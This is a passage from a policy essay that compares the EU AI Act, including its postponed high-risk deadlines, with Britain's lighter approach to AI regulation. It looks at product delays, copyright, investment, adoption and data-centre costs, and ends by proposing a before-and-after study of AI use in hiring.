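| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Other parts of the Act have gone ahead. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The amendment also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

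Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only gained time. That seems right about the high-risk duties, which most companies will still face eventually. The extra time is useful only if the standards are ready before it runs out. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

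Because of the delay, British companies can't yet be gaining much from avoiding the high-risk duties, since their European competitors don't have to meet them either. At most, some of those competitors have spent money preparing.

### Which laws delay products

The best evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. That is a difference of about 15 releases in eight years.

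The delays rarely affected the best models. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a standard index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on the model from the start. GovAI found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that a company delayed or withheld in either market.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its rules on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. People who cite past delays as a reason for Britain to avoid an AI law are therefore mostly citing the effects of data protection law, which Britain also has.

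Consumer products have had longer delays. According to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, Meta's chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States, and Google's AI summaries of search results arrived nine months after their US launch. In June 2026 Apple announced it would not offer its new assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that it was still unavailable there on 1 July.

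Apple's dispute is about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access, so repealing the AI Act would not settle it. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that Apple complained it would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. The Commission replied that nothing in the law stopped Apple from launching, and that the company had merely asked for an 18-month exemption.

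Companies' own explanations also deserve some suspicion. Many European policymakers think companies hold products back to make a political point, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A company that wants weaker rules has a reason to blame the current ones for delaying a product that wasn't ready anyway. GovAI found nine cases where the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support.

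### What British companies save

A British company that sells only in Britain avoids the AI Act. One that makes admissions software only for English schools, for example, escapes the high-risk duties that a French competitor will face from December 2027. British employers and banks also avoid the Act's duties on users of high-risk systems, unless they use the systems' results in the EU.

Lighter British rules save exporters much less than they save companies that sell only in Britain, because the EU's AI Act still applies to what exporters sell in the EU, which buys about two-fifths of Britain's exports. A London company that sells hiring software to an employer in Lyon, for example, saves nothing on that sale.

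The saving can shrink further through the Brussels effect, the tendency of firms to follow EU rules worldwide because separate products for separate markets cost more. Suppose a company has already paid for an EU version of its software. Dropping the EU features in Britain would save £50,000 a year, but maintaining a second version would cost £100,000. The company will sell the EU version in both markets, and its British customers will get logging and human oversight that no British law requires. This gives British users some protection without new legislation, although no British regulator can enforce the EU rules for them.

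The Brussels effect is weaker when a company can easily separate its markets. Apple can switch off Siri AI on European iPhones and leave it on elsewhere. Delayed launches therefore support the case for light-touch regulation by showing that EU rules have drawbacks and that companies don't always apply those rules outside the EU. With software sold to businesses, though, most of the expense is in design, testing and documentation, and a company that has done this work for the EU can't recover the money by selling a different version in Britain.

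Data protection shows how Britain can do better than the EU under almost the same law. Arnal, in *AI at Risk in the EU*, compares how both handled Meta's plan to train AI on its users' public posts. British regulators quickly decided that Meta could rely on its "legitimate interest", while the EU's more complicated system of national and European authorities took longer. GovAI likewise attributes Britain's smaller share of delays to clearer guidance and less aggressive enforcement. Britain could keep this advantage even with a binding AI law if its regulators stayed quick and clear.

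Britain and the EU still share some regulatory costs. In his speech, Draghi cited research that the EU's data protection law had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones. Britain kept most of that law after Brexit. The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, groups Britain with the EU as places that "regulate first, innovate later". Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, reported that nearly 60% of small European technology companies in the association's surveys blamed regulation for delays in product development, as did 44% of small American companies, even though the US has no federal AI law.

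In *Me, myself and AI*, Robinson thinks that Britain could attract companies that find the EU too restrictive but want more clarity than the United States offers. But Robinson warns that companies working in several countries have to learn each new set of rules, so too much divergence could make Britain less attractive, especially as its market is smaller.

### Copyright and data mining

British copyright law is stricter than the EU's in a way that matters a lot to AI developers, because training a model involves copying huge amounts of text, images or music. British law allows copying for computer analysis without permission only for non-commercial research. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy for commercial purposes too, as long as they have lawful access to the work and its owner has not opted out. Courts are still deciding how far this covers generative AI.

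British ministers know about the problem. The government's AI plan of January 2025, which Robinson quotes, called for data-mining rules "at least as competitive as the EU". Ministers had just proposed an exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, but musicians, authors and publishers opposed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left the rule unchanged and only required the government to report on the subject.

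A court case shows how this can push investment abroad. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that an image model made by the British company Stability AI was not itself an infringing copy of photographs owned by Getty Images. Getty had already dropped its claim about how the model was trained because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. Under that ruling, a company faces less legal risk if it trains its model abroad and then sells it to British customers.

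Parliament may have good reasons to protect authors and musicians. But a government that wants Britain to be the easier place to build AI would gain more by settling the copyright question than by avoiding rules on hiring software. The EU may also give up its advantage. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the EU is reviewing its copyright rules to protect authors better, which could make the newest models harder to get there.

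### Investment, adoption and data centres

Investment figures partly support CapX's optimism about Britain's place in the AI race. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index put private investment in British AI companies at $4.5 billion in 2024, more than in any EU country. France had $2.6 billion and Germany about $2 billion. But Britain already had this lead before the AI Act's first duties took effect in February 2025.

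Sweden has less than a sixth of Britain's population but attracted almost as much in the same year, $4.3 billion, even though it was about to face the same AI Act as France. The United States attracted $109 billion, so the difference between Britain and its neighbours is tiny compared with the gap between all of them and America.

AI adoption is similar in Britain and the EU. In autumn 2025 the Office for National Statistics found that 23% of British businesses used some form of AI. Eurostat's figure for EU businesses that year was 20%, up from 13.5% in 2024. Only the British survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees, and the questions differ, so the three-point gap means very little. Adoption varies much more within the EU, from 42% in Denmark to about 5% in Romania. The AI Act applies in both countries, so it can't explain that range.

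Britain's data-centre capacity is also unremarkable. The government estimated it at about 1.6 gigawatts in 2024. The consultancy McKinsey put demand that year at about 10 gigawatts for the EU, Britain, Norway and Switzerland combined. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Britain has about a sixth of the total, close to its share of the region's economy.

AI law probably has little effect on where companies build data centres, because moving the servers from Paris to London would not exempt a model sold in France from EU rules. Electricity matters far more. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so a price difference of £30 per megawatt-hour adds about £26 million a year to the bill. That is about 90 times the top estimate for setting up a quality management system. British industry paid some of the highest electricity prices in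 the developed world in 2024. A company also needs a grid connection before it can use any power.

Capital and market size matter too. Draghi's report found that 40 of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe that reached a $1 billion valuation between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States, which has more venture capital and a huge domestic market. Britain can offer lighter rules than the EU, but it has fewer customers at home, and Brexit made some customers in the EU harder to reach.

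Advocates tend to rely on individual cases. ITIF's *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) cites Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data, which chose London for a headquarters and avoided the EU. Regulation may well have influenced that decision. But London has other attractions that predate the AI Act, including Google DeepMind, several strong universities nearby, a large financial industry and the English language.

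### Whether clear rules raise adoption

Supporters of the Act argue that it has economic benefits too, because people use AI more when they trust it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page asserts that the law and related policies will strengthen uptake, investment and innovation. This could happen in markets where buyers struggle to judge quality. A hospital choosing diagnostic software, for example, can't easily tell a good product from a bad one, and may buy neither. If every product has to pass the same requirements, the hospital can buy with more confidence, and the makers of good products no longer lose sales because of bad ones.

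The Commission has not shown that the AI Act has had this effect. Its 2025 working paper mostly repeats the predictions of its original impact assessment. Better and cheaper models are a more likely cause of rising adoption in both the EU and Britain. Eurostat's figure for EU adoption rose from 13.5% to 20% as the Act's first duties took effect, but British adoption also rose quickly, from 9% in 2023, without any such law. Neither Britain's lead in investment nor the EU's rising adoption proves that one approach to regulation is better for the economy.

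The postponement creates a chance to test both theories. Researchers could measure how many companies in Britain and several EU countries use AI for hiring, which becomes high-risk in December 2027, and for a task with almost no duties, such as forecasting sales. They would take these measurements before and after that date. If EU companies then fell behind British ones in using AI for hiring but kept pace in forecasting, the high-risk duties would be the likely reason. If EU companies pulled ahead in hiring, that would support the argument about trust. Companies may change their plans before the deadline, so the researchers would need to start collecting data well before it.
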